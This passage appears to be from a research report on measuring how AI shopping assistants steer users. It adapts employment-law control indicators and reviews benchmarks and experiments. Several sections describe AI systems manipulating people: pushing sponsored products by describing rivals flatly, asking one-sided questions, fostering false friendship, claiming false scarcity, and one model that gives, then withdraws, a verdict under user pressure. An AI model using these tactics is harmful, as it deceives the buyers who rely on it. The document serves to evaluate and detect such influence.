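| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

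Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points. This increase is close to Dahl's measure of power, because the interface stayed the same and the books the chatbot promoted were chosen at random. The five models did not differ significantly.

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was only 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. This is discouraging for rules that rely on disclosure. People may notice that a book is sponsored without realising that the chatbot's description of the *other* books is also part of the advertisement.

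Much of the persuasion seems to have come from how the chatbots described the other books. They added caveats to these books or described them in a flat sentence or two, while sponsored books got about 67 more words. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did this. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics separately, so they cannot be sure that the tactics caused the choices. Every participant could still pick another book, so the tactics would not have counted as a restriction under a legal checklist that covered only whether the alternatives were available.

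Participants whom the chatbot had persuaded did not seem to value their books less than the others did. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. About 5 percentage points fewer of the persuaded participants kept the book after learning about the sponsorship. Since most people preferred a dollar, the choice of book may not have seemed worth much thought, and people might resist persuasion more when choosing a mortgage.

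These chatbots steered people because the researchers told them to, so the experiment measures how well they can steer people, not how ordinary assistants behave. But a company that runs a shopping assistant could give it the same instruction, and models seem likely to follow it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a mild suggestion from the operator, the company that deploys the model.

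The same paper found that users could largely undo the nudge with a short request, such as asking for a table. Across ten open-source models, the most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, and with two OpenAI models it eliminated them. A tester should therefore measure what an assistant recommends both by default and after such a request, because the difference shows how much users' protection depends on knowing what to ask.

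### Missing options

An assistant can restrict a buyer's choice before it recommends anything. If a sponsored laptop has an excellent screen and a poor battery, the assistant can ask how much the buyer cares about the screen, never mention the battery, and then recommend the laptop that best fits the answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studied this mechanism with simulated shoppers. The part of the system that made the final recommendation had no information about which product was sponsored, so checking that part for bias would not have revealed the problem. The simulation does not show how often real buyers would end up with the wrong product.

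An AI assistant can leave options out without restricting the user, since shoppers don't want to read about hundreds of similar products. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a store that offers two products and an AI system that also finds a third elsewhere, so buyers have more choice with the system than without it. A fair test has to compare the assistant's list with what the person would have seen without it, as well as with everything on the market.

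The paper also distinguishes assistants that help people compare products from agents that select on their behalf. Meta's Muse, for example, can research products and buy them with the user's approval. Such an agent may discard the option the user would have preferred before it asks for approval. A tester could record every product the agent considered, put back one discarded product chosen at random, and count how often users switch to it. If they rarely did, the agent would have saved them time with little loss of choice.

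In real shopping data, people do look at the products assistants name, though less often than the experiments might suggest. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), written by two employees of Scrunch AI, linked people's conversations with assistants to their later visits to 20 large online retailers. Among people who had stayed away from a store for at least a week, visits to a product rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers in the day after an assistant named it. On days when people viewed a product page at the store, 44% viewed a product named in their own answer, while 1.5% viewed one named in a similar answer given to someone else.

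Assistants did not choose products at random, so some of these people may have been planning to look at the product anyway. The study is more useful as a warning that records can be incomplete. After answers that recommended a product, 89% of the visits carried no sign that they had come from an assistant, often because people searched for the product themselves. A tester who counted only clicks on the assistant's links would miss most of these visits.

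### AI agents that direct workers

The legal indicators apply directly when an AI agent pays someone to work. Suppose an agent hires people to photograph shop shelves, checks each picture, and offers no more jobs to anyone who uploads late. The German crowdworker did much the same work for an app. A court could look for instructions, supervision and sanctions in the agent's conduct, as it would with any other software. Deciding who the employer is might be harder, since the candidates would include the user who gave the agent its goal, the company that runs it, and any platform through which it found the worker.

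*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* grades AI agents as managers. A tester could extend it with simulated workers who follow a script, some politely declining a task and others accepting it. The tester would then compare the pay, deadlines and number of jobs the agent offered each group afterwards, which would show whether the agent penalises refusal. Measuring how strongly the penalties affect people would require real workers with real money at stake.

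### DarkBench

Existing benchmarks cover parts of the three indicators under other names, but they are a small part of the field. Seven principles, including freedom and autonomy, together accounted for only about 10% of the 791 AI ethics measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate people against their own intentions. Three of the tested models also judged the answers. This may have introduced some bias, because when judging whether answers favoured the developer's products, the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models than the other two judges were. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All of these models date from 2024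 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

Two of the six patterns resemble the courts' indicators. "Brand bias", which appeared in 29% of the relevant conversations, means favouring the developer's own products, a form of restricted choice. "User retention" (77%) means fostering a false sense of friendship, which could make it harder to leave. But the overall score also averages in "harmful generation", such as giving advice on committing a crime. A model that gives such advice is doing what its user asked, so a high overall score is weak evidence that the model controls anyone.

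*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five of the six patterns work on people, which DarkBench had not done. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that slipped the patterns into its answers. Participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained the patterns when they had no protection, and 53.7% when they were warned at the moment a pattern appeared.

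The 18-point difference is the effect of the warning. The 71.7% does not measure influence, because no group received the same recommendations without the dark patterns. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% of them never flagged one that contained a dark pattern, and the successful warnings did not make them flag more. Asking users whether a chatbot has manipulated them therefore cannot replace observing their behaviour.

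### HumanAgencyBench and its successor

HumanAgencyBench tests whether assistants leave people in charge. Sturgeon and colleagues ran 500 tests for each of six behaviours on 25 models. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

The test of deferring important decisions is the closest to a legal indicator. A simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Models typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Scores averaged 60% for Anthropic's models and 18% for xAI's.

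Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on value manipulation, scoring 25%. In this test, the simulated user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to weigh it against an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the user's priority. Leaving people in charge can mean either doing what they ask or declining to, so a developer could improve one score in a way that lowers the other.

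Scores also changed sharply between versions. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89% on maintaining social boundaries, which includes declining to become a user's romantic partner, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. A result for one version of a model is therefore not a reliable guide to the next, just as a ruling on Uber's 2016 app is not a reliable guide to its 2025 app.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) adapted HumanAgencyBench and 25 other sets of criteria into 809 measures. They tested ten more recent models in conversations of up to six turns, in which a simulated user kept pushing for a bad answer. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of cases, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. On the criteria from HumanAgencyBench, the figures were 72.7% and 45.8%. These results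 can't be compared with the original HumanAgencyBench scores because the test format is too different.

Some of the results bear on how hard it is for users to leave. The models avoided messages that might solicit further interaction in only 1.7% of conversations, and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%. The first criterion is much broader than the one in the audit of companion apps. Depending on how the judge applied it, it could cover a harmless offer of more help as well as a plea not to go, so the 1.7% figure may be less alarming than it looks next to that audit.

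In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure job against a better one in another city. Terra offered a way to compare them. When the user became frustrated and demanded a verdict, Terra answered, "Turn down this offer," then withdrew the verdict when the user challenged it. The final message alone would have looked like balanced advice, so a tester has to judge the whole conversation.

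An AI model judged the conversations in ImpactBench. When it scored a sample of them three times, it gave the same verdict each time in 82.5% of cases. It agreed with most human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That makes it reliable enough to distinguish Terra, which showed the desired behaviour in 75.1% of cases, from DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 59.2%, but not to rank Terra above GPT-5.6 Luna, at 74.9%.

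## How would the indicators become an evaluation?

To turn the indicators into an evaluation, a tester has to decide what to measure, what counts as evidence and how many warning signs are too many. Suppose a retailer has built an AI assistant that helps people choose a washing machine, and manufacturers can pay to sponsor their machines. The assistant, the test and its results are invented.

### Defining the property

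"AI influence" is too broad to test, so the tester has to specify whose choices might change, in which direction and over what period. Here the test measures how far the assistant moves buyers towards a sponsored washing machine within one conversation. It doesn't measure whether buyers regret the purchase a year later or whether the assistant makes them spend more time on the website, so an assistant with a good score could still influence people in those ways.

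Test designers often neglect to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers discussed whether the benchmark was valid. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, such as how it defined what the benchmark was testing.

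### Choosing the indicators

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of studies from several disciplines, offers a ready-made list of six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct workers by *restricting* what they can see or do and by *recommending* what the software's designer would prefer. They evaluate workers by *recording* and *rating* what they do, and discipline them by *replacing* some and *rewarding* others.

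Recommending is the most useful addition to the legal lists, because courts have sometimes treated suggestions as the opposite of control. In the Take Eat Easy case, the lower court found that the company gave no orders, partly because its app only suggested routes. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended which customers its salespeople should approach. The salespeople could not see the reasons for the recommendations, often disagreed with them, and only pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them.

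A shop cannot fire its customers, so replacing has no close equivalent. The nearest thing is worse service for a buyer who turns down a recommendation. The other mechanisms carry over more easily:

| Indicator | Workplace mechanism | What the tester compares | Present if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Recommending | The same request, with a different machine sponsored each time | The assistant recommends a machine at least 10 points more often when it is sponsored |
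| One-sided questions | Restricting | The assistant's questions and a list of the main differences between the machines | At least 10% of conversations cover only the sponsored machine's strengths |
| Use of records | Recording and rating | The same request from accounts with high and low past spending | Average recommended prices differ by at least 5% |
| Penalty | Replacing (loosely) | The same follow-up question after the buyer accepts or rejects the first recommendation | Answers after a rejection leave out at least 10% more of the requested facts |
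| Reward | Rewarding | The price offered to buyers who accept or reject the first recommendation | A discount depends on accepting it |

Recording and rating share a row so that monitoring does not dominate the score. The OECD's survey of managers, for example, listed four uses of software for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. Counting a firm's yes answers would give monitoring nearly twice as much weight as either instruction or evaluation.

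The cut-offs in the last column are judgment calls. Rismani and colleagues found that many measures of AI ethics lack guidance on what result should prompt a change to the system. The tester should at least publish the cut-offs before running the test, so nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

### Running the test

The tester writes a program that simulates the buyers and runs 400 conversations for each comparison. Each buyer has fixed preferences that the assistant cannot see, such as caring twice as much about noise as about energy use.

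*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* shows why the tester needs to know these preferences. In its example, an assistant asks two headphone buyers whether comfort or battery life matters more to them. Both say comfort, and both get the same recommendation. The recommended pair suits one buyer, who cares most about comfort. The other cares most about a third feature, which the assistant never asked about, and would have been better off with the rival pair. The two transcripts are identical, so nobody could tell from them which buyer got bad advice.

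In the invented results, the assistant recommends a washing machine in 64% of conversations when the machine is sponsored and in 41% when it is not. This 23-point difference is well above the cut-off, so promotion is present. Recommended prices differ by only 2% between the two kinds of account, answers do not get worse after a rejection, and no discount depends on accepting the first recommendation. Two people still have to judge the assistant's questions.

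### Do the raters agree?

The raters independently read the same 100 conversations and mark those in which the questions were one-sided:

| | Rater B: one-sided | Rater B: balanced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: one-sided** | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| **Rater A: balanced** | 2 | 83 | 85 |
| **Total** | 9 | 91 | 100 |

They agree on 90 conversations, but one-sided questions are rare, so two raters who marked conversations at random would also agree most of the time. If A marked 15% of conversations one-sided and B marked 9%, without reading any of them, both would say "one-sided" in 1.35% of cases (0.15 × 0.09) and "balanced" in 77.35% (0.85 × 0.91), so they would agree 78.7% of the time by chance.

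Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.787) / (1 − 0.787) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each rater had marked half of the conversations as one-sided and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80. Raw agreement, such as the 83% between ImpactBench's AI judge and its human experts, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each side answered yes.

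The disagreement matters because the cut-off is 10%. By A's count, one-sided questions are present and the assistant has two indicators, but by B's count it has one. Under a two-of-five rule, the result would depend on which rater did the counting.

Worker questionnaires provide a more encouraging figure. Röttgen, Dzaack and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management*, asked ten psychologists to sort questions by the kind of control each was meant to cover, and reported a kappa of 0.754 for the final 11 (using Fleiss's version, which allows more than two raters). But they had chosen those 11 from a pool of 27 largely because the psychologists agreed on them, so a new group of experts would give a fairer figure. It is also easier to agree that a question is about monitoring than that a particular company monitors too much.

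A tester can improve agreement between raters by giving them a narrower task. The tester could list the features on which the machines differ and have raters tick the ones the assistant mentioned, instead of asking whether the questions were "fair". In the headphone study, an AI judge did something similar. When it checked whether the questions covered the real trade-off between two products, it failed all 20 sampled conversations from a deliberately biased assistant. It passed all 20 when it checked only whether the final recommendation fitted the buyer's answers, although five had left the simulated buyer noticeably worse off.

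### Does the score measure steering?

Two raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, so construct validity needs separate evidence. Röttgen and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence for their questionnaire, and a tester could collect the same kinds for the washing-machine assistant.

One check is whether the test agrees with other tests of much the same thing. Among 100 German warehouse workers, scores on the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on an older 20-question one from *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire*. Scores should also be fairly unrelated to things the test is not supposed to measure. Their correlation with how easy workers found the software to use was only 0.23. An AI evaluation should pass a similar check, because otherwise it might penalise assistants for being popular or well designed.

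The test should also give different scores to groups known to differ. People doing small online jobs for a digital platform averaged 2.57 on the questionnaire's five-point scale, compared with 1.79 for people in a wide range of ordinary jobs. A tester can create such groups for an AI assistant by changing its instructions. The headphone study compared three versions: one asked neutral questions, one was told that the platform would benefit from a particular sale but that it should stay helpful, and one was told to ask about the sponsor's strengths and omit the rival's. Simulated buyers ended up with the sponsored product in 40%, 40% and 70% of cases, respectively. A valid test should give the first two versions about the same score, even though only the second had a commercial instruction.

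The most important check is whether the score predicts what real buyers do. The tester could recruit buyers, randomly choose which machine is sponsored, and measure how much more often buyers choose a machine when it is sponsored. This applies Dahl's subtraction to sponsorship. Repeating the experiment with many assistants would show whether those with more indicators influence buyers' choices more.

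Some plausible indicators would probably fail this check because they can detect an attempt to steer someone but not measure how well it works. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. Such praise would therefore be an excellent sign that someone had told the chatbot to sell. But it appeared in almost all of these conversations, so it did not predict which ones ended with a sponsored book.

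### Asking people about control

Asking buyers whether the assistant controlled them would be easier, since researchers already have questionnaires that do this for workers. *Perceived Algorithmic Control* (Alizadeh, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) divides control into seven forms and measures it with 33 items. *Measuring Workers' Perceptions of Algorithmic Control* describes an earlier stage of such work, which involved five academic experts, three workers who helped refine the wording, and 98 more who rated the items. A shorter scale used in *Navigating autonomy* includes the statement "The platform uses algorithms to continuously track my work progress."

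Workers can often answer such questions accurately. *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire* tested its questions on 1,332 gig workers and found that the workers' perceptions reflected which practices were present, not just differences between individuals. For example, a courier knows whether an app assigns shifts because the shifts appear on the screen every week.

Buyers are in a worse position to judge. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbots tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61% chose one, but only 22% reported noticing any bias. So a questionnaire would miss most of this influence. It could still record what buyers can see, such as a discount that disappears when they say no, and what they expect to happen if they refuse.

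People's feelings about control are also a poor guide to how much control they are under. *How Algorithmic Management Influences Gig Workers' Job Crafting* surveyed 687 gig workers. Those who reported more algorithmic management felt less autonomous but also found the work more like a game.

### How many indicators are enough?

The error rates of threshold rules such as two of five or three of seven are easy to work out for an imaginary case.

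Suppose a harmless assistant shows each indicator with probability 0.2, perhaps because of a design quirk or a rater's mistake, and that the indicators are independent. With five indicators, the chance that it shows none is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that it shows exactly one is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The remaining 26% is the chance that it shows two or more, so a two-of-five rule would wrongly flag about a quarter of harmless assistants. Suppose also that an assistant that does control its users shows each indicator with probability 0.7.

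| Rule | Harmless flagged, independent indicators | Controlling flagged, independent indicators | Harmless flagged, indicators always together | Controlling flagged, indicators always together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 97% | 20% | 70% |
| 3 of 7 | 15% | 97% | 20% | 70% |
| 1 of 13 | 95% | Almost 100% | 20% | 70% |

If the indicators are independent, requiring three of seven produces far fewer false accusations than requiring two of five, and misses no more of the controlling systems. The Luxembourg bill's threshold for a presumption, one of 13, would flag nearly everyone. As a measure of control, the OECD's definition of algorithmic management has the same weakness, because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses any one of 15 kinds of software.

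Requiring three of seven indicators has no advantage if the indicators always occur together, because seven indicators then contain no more information than one and every rule gives the same result. Real indicators are likely to fall between this extreme and full independence. In the German questionnaire, the correlation between monitoring and feedback was 0.61 among online workers. Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, surveyed 978 Swedish logistics workers and found that their 11 questions all reflected a single underlying factor. Error rates that assume independence are therefore probably too low for long lists.

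Even a fairly accurate rule wrongly flags many assistants if controlling ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assistants are controlling. If the indicators were independent, the two-of-five rule would flag 97 of them, along with 236 assistants that are not controlling, so only 29% of the flags would be correct. The three-of-seven rule would raise this to 42%.

A tester can grade the result instead of answering yes or no. Nilsson and colleagues added up workers' answers and divided the scale into three equal bands. They found that 57% of workers had little or no exposure to algorithmic management, 34% had moderate exposure and 9% had high exposure. After adjustment for factors such as age and income, severe psychological distress was about 1.5 times as common in the middle band as in the lowest, and 2.1 times as common in the highest. This suggests that the bands capture a real difference,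 although a one-off survey cannot show that the software caused the distress. Bands also have cut-offs, but moving a cut-off by a point matters less when it shifts a result into the next band than when it reverses a yes-or-no verdict.

### Counting compared with a court's judgment

A court that looks at the whole relationship, rather than counting indicators, can let one feature decide the case, as the UK Supreme Court did with the Deliveroo riders' right to send a substitute. It can also recognise that several indicators come from one mechanism. If the washing-machine assistant recommended the sponsored machine every time but did nothing else suspicious, it would pass a two-of-five test, although a sensible judge would object.

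This flexibility means that nobody can calculate a court's error rate in advance, and that different judges may reach different results on the same facts, as the Portuguese cases show. A tester could keep the count but add an exception for extreme cases, so that a difference of 40 percentage points or more in how often the assistant recommends a sponsored machine, for example, might be enough by itself.

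Weighting the indicators would be better still. Davidov's prediction models used weights learned from judges' decisions. A tester could instead learn the weights from experiments with buyers, giving more weight to the indicators that changed choices the most. This would take comparable experiments on at least dozens of assistants, because with only a handful the weights would mostly reflect chance.

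### Power held and power used

So far, the test has measured what the assistant does under its current instructions, which the retailer could change at any time. Suppose the tester tells the same assistant to sell the sponsored machine as hard as it can, and the 23-point difference grows to 50 points. Which figure should go into the score?

French employment law supports the larger figure, because its test is whether a company has the power to sanction, even if it has not used it. Political philosophy offers a deeper reason in Philip Pettit's argument that a person is dominated when someone else holds uncontrolled power over them. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Wright (2022), in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy*, summarises how James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad apply this idea to ride-hailing and food delivery. They argue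 that platforms that promise to treat workers better are only stating how they intend to use their power, and still hold it. The same objection would apply to a retailer's promise not to use its assistant for hard selling.

But power held may not distinguish assistants well. The power to discipline someone helps separate employers from ordinary clients, so it is useful evidence for a French court even if the company never uses it. The ability to persuade shoppers is much more common. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the five leading models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness when instructed to promote certain books. If most assistants use models like these, most would score similarly on power held.

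Pettit's emphasis on *uncontrolled* power suggests examining the checks on each retailer instead, since retailers with equally persuasive models may face very different ones. Evaluators could ask whether buyers can switch off sponsored recommendations, whether the retailer publishes changes to the assistant's instructions or could rewrite them overnight without outsiders noticing, and whether buyers have a comparable shop to go to.

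The tester should therefore report power used and power held as separate results. Power used is the better trigger for further investigation, because nearly every developer would have to defend itself if power held were the trigger. Power held, together with the checks on it, should determine how often the tester returns. For example, a retailer that can make its assistant much pushier in an afternoon needs unannounced tests, even if it did well on the last one.

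### Shifting the burden to the developer

A rebuttable presumption would suit an evaluation with this many false alarms. If an assistant showed at least two of the five indicators, the tester would presume that it steered buyers, and the retailer could try to prove otherwise. Like a platform under the Platform Work Directive, the retailer holds most of the evidence, including the logs, the instructions and the results of its own experiments. The Directive does not apply to shopping assistants, so the scheme would need its own basis, such as a new law or a condition for certification.

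The retailer could rebut the presumption by explaining the indicator. For example, the assistant may recommend sponsored machines more often because they come with a longer warranty. To prove this, the retailer would have to show that the assistant recommends a machine just as often when it has the longer warranty but no sponsor. Even if the warranty is the reason, Lord Leggatt's question about Uber's ten-minute log-off still applies: does the assistant push the machine harder than the warranty justifies?

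The retailer could also show that its buyers do not respond. However, a finding of "no significant effect" from a small randomised experiment would prove little. If about 40% of buyers choose the sponsored machine, an experiment with two groups of 100 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it could easily miss a large effect. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 people in each group. The tester should therefore set the standard in advance, for example that the estimated effect plus its margin of error must be below 10 points. This is harder to meet than finding no significant effect, and a small company might need help paying for the experiment.

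If the retailer refused to provide evidence, the presumption would stand. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but they could still hand over only the logs that favor them, so the tester should choose which logs to sample.

### What access would a tester need?

Salvi and colleagues note that it is difficult to audit a conversational assistant without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. Wu's description of algorithmic management as four layers of software gives a more detailed list of what to ask for:

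| Layer | What it does | What the tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collects and prepares information about people | The stored profile for each test account, and permission to create accounts with invented histories |
| Model | Predicts what is likely to happen | Any scores the system gives buyers, such as how much they are likely to spend |
| Decision | Turns predictions into actions | The assistant's instructions, the list of sponsored machines and the products it considered but did not show |
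| Feedback | Records responses and adjusts the system | Logs of real conversations, results of the retailer's experiments and the goal that the system is adjusted to meet |

The most valuable permission for a tester is to change which product is sponsored, but most discussions of transparency omit it. Without it, the tester can observe that the assistant often recommends a sponsored machine but cannot rule out that it does so because the machine is good. The tester also needs the retailer to keep the same version of the assistant throughout the test. Otherwise, the tester could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of sponsorship.

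Outsiders currently have much less information. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google says ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summaries in its search results. Google selects these ads from existing campaigns, and advertisers cannot bid separately for space in the summaries. Meta's official documents describe shopping features in its assistant but disclose no paid placement or ranking of advertisers within the answers. An outsider relying on those documents could not tell which recommendations, if any, a company had paid for.

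An outsider with no special access could test three of the five indicators on the washing-machine assistant by opening accounts and posing as a buyer. These three indicators are the use of past spending, worse answers after a rejection, and discounts for accepting. Promotion and one-sided questions are harder to test because the tester must know which machine is sponsored. Only these last two indicators raised any concern in the invented results.

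## Where does the comparison with employment fail?

Unlike drivers, people who use the washing-machine assistant asked for help, are not paid by the retailer, and can close the chat and shop elsewhere. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, but others suggest that a different branch of law, such as consumer law, would be a better guide to what AI systems do to their users.

### Users ask for advice and can leave

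Most users can give up a chatbot without losing an income, which is a good reason not to describe them as its subordinates.

But people can still be vulnerable to an adviser they chose to consult. Patients and solicitors' clients also seek advice voluntarily, yet English law is especially suspicious of large gifts they make to their advisers.

Leaving an AI agent may also be harder than it seems. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a report by Britain's competition and consumer protection regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warns that people may struggle to switch agents if they cannot take their preferences and the agent's "memory" with them. The CMA also expects that people who delegate for a long time may get worse at spotting errors. Even if they were free to leave, they would then be less likely to notice a reason to. These are predictions, and a tester would have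 to check them for each product.

### Good advice is not control

Most people do what a good doctor recommends, and nobody says that the doctor controls them. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) treats giving truthful, unbiased reasons as clearly acceptable influence and threatening violence as clearly unacceptable. Many suspected cases of manipulation fall in between. Dahl's subtraction cannot separate the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones, because honest advice and a threat may change behaviour by the same amount.

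A tester can make progress by finding out what the advice responds to. Suppose two shopping assistants each change the choices of 30 buyers in 100. The tester first changes what the buyer needs, then changes which machine has a sponsor:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers whose choice the assistant changes | 30% | 30% |
| Recommendation changes when the buyer's needs change | 80% | 10% |
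| Recommendation changes when the sponsor changes | 2% | 60% |

The assistants have equal influence, but A's advice depends on the buyer's needs, while B's depends on what the sponsor pays. A's advice could still be bad, since an assistant can respond to the right facts and draw the wrong conclusion.

### A legal status is not a quantity

Labour courts make a yes-or-no decision about whether one party owes another the minimum wage, paid leave or protection from dismissal. The answer depends partly on the purpose of the right. In *Aslam*, Lord Leggatt interpreted the British legislation in light of its purpose, which is to protect people who have little say over their pay and conditions. A judge could therefore find the same degree of control sufficient for one right and insufficient for another, whereas a measurement of AI influence should not depend on how it will be used.

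Courts treat control as a matter of degree but have no unit for it, so nobody can say that Uber's London app controlled its drivers twice as much as Deliveroo's controlled its riders. The legal thresholds therefore can't be carried over to AI influence. Portugal's threshold of two criteria out of six determines when a platform has to prove its case, and there is no reason the same number should mark the point at which an AI system steers people strongly. The lack of a unit is less of a problem for choosing what to observe, because a ten-minute log-off is a fact about the app however a court uses it.

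### Persuasion leaves no sanction to find

Behavioural scientists define a "nudge" as a change in how options are presented that leaves them all open and barely changes the incentives. Uber has used nudges on drivers who were about to stop work. Bermúdez and colleagues cite the message, "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings." The target was arbitrary, and drivers who logged off anyway lost nothing. A search for sanctions would therefore miss this message, even though it came from the kind of app the legal tests were about.

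Influence through argument is even harder to detect with these tests. The AI systems that out-persuaded elite debaters did so by quickly writing many claims, without penalizing anyone or hiding any options.

A randomised experiment can find an effect even when no sanction is involved, so the evaluation can still work. But it would work just as well without the legal indicators, so it doesn't justify using them. Useful indicators of persuasion would have to come from research on persuasion.

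### The satellite navigation problem

A satellite navigation system gives instructions at every junction, tracks the car's position and shows two or three routes out of hundreds. It would meet all three criteria on a checklist of instructions, monitoring and restricted choice, yet few people would say it controls the driver.

Uber's French drivers could lose money by leaving the suggested route, while a family on holiday that misses a turn faces no penalty and simply gets a new route. A checklist that counted instructions and monitoring only when people who disobey face consequences would no longer wrongly classify the family's navigation system as controlling. But it would also miss every chatbot that works by persuasion.

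The navigation system has steering power, and a test of steering power should detect it. But it would be a mistake to call that result evidence of control.

### Who would the controller be?

Labour courts look for an employer, a person or company that can pay wages and appear in court. An AI model cannot be the employer because, as Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* points out, AI agents have no legal personality. The remaining candidates are the model's developer, the business that deploys it, and perhaps a sponsor.

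Under the British consumer guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business that deploys an AI agent is responsible for the agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if someone else designed the agent. The law firm Cooley (2026) concludes that the company that designed or trained the underlying model is not legally responsible for breaches of consumer law. The guidance likens the AI agent to an employee and treats the user as a customer, whereas the comparison with gig work likens the user to a worker.

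Holding the shop responsible makes sense for compensation, because buyers know which shop they dealt with. But it does not show where the steering came from or who could stop it. A tester can find out by changing one company's contribution at a time, rewriting the shop's instructions while keeping the model, then swapping the model while keeping the instructions. In the book-shopping study, an instruction to persuade had a large effect with all five models, so the steering came mainly from whoever wrote the instruction. In the study of stored user profiles, however, some models became more agreeable and others did not, which points to the developers. A ruling that held only one company responsible could therefore overlook the other's contribution.

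Mbioh (2025), in *Beyond possessive agency*, doubts that the steering belongs to either side. Mbioh argues that EU and British law wrongly treats platforms such as TikTok and YouTube as neutral tools that carry out the user's wishes. In fact, the user and the recommendation system continually reshape each other's behaviour. A simplified version of TikTok's ranking formula, which became public through a *New York Times* investigation in 2021, illustrates the point:

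Score = (*P*like × *V*like) + (*P*comment × *V*comment) + (*E*playtime × *V*playtime) + (*P*play × *V*play)

Each *P* is the predicted probability that this user will like, comment on or play a video, and *E* is how long they will probably watch. Each *V* is the weight the system gives that action. The predictions come from what users have done before, so users help determine their own feeds. But the company has far more power over those feeds, because it decides that the formula should reward engagement and users cannot change that.

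The law may treat the user of a shopping agent as the one in control. A US appeals court recently lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held, on the evidence before it, that under the federal computer fraud law it is the user directing the agent who accesses Amazon's systems. Bristows considers it unsettled whether a consumer and an AI agent have a legal agency relationship, which would normally oblige the agent to put the consumer first.

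The CMA worries that an AI agent may not be a "faithful servant". This concern fits the washing-machine assistant better than the comparison with a boss does, because the assistant works for the buyer while a manufacturer pays for its recommendations. Tests for employment status were not designed to detect such conflicts of interest.

### One washing machine, four other laws

Suppose Marta needs a washing machine for a small flat. The retailer's AI assistant asks about capacity and spin speed, which are the strengths of a sponsored machine, but never about noise. It recommends that machine for €900, does not mention the sponsor, and falsely says that only three are left. Marta buys it. If the questions had been neutral, she would have bought a quieter one for €600.

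The false claim is realistic. CMS's *AI shopping agents* says companies might use false scarcity and countdown timers in shopping agents, especially if they earn a percentage of each sale. Labour law does not help Marta, because she has not done any work.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only when several conditions are all met. Someone must have marketed, put into service or used an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Significant harm must also result or be reasonably likely.

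The false stock claim is deceptive, and an experiment could show that the assistant changes buyers' decisions. But a loss of €300 is probably not significant harm. The draft that Bermúdez and colleagues discussed covered only physical and psychological harm, so it would not have counted this loss. The ban would fit better if the assistant used the same tactics to sell large loans to people already in debt.

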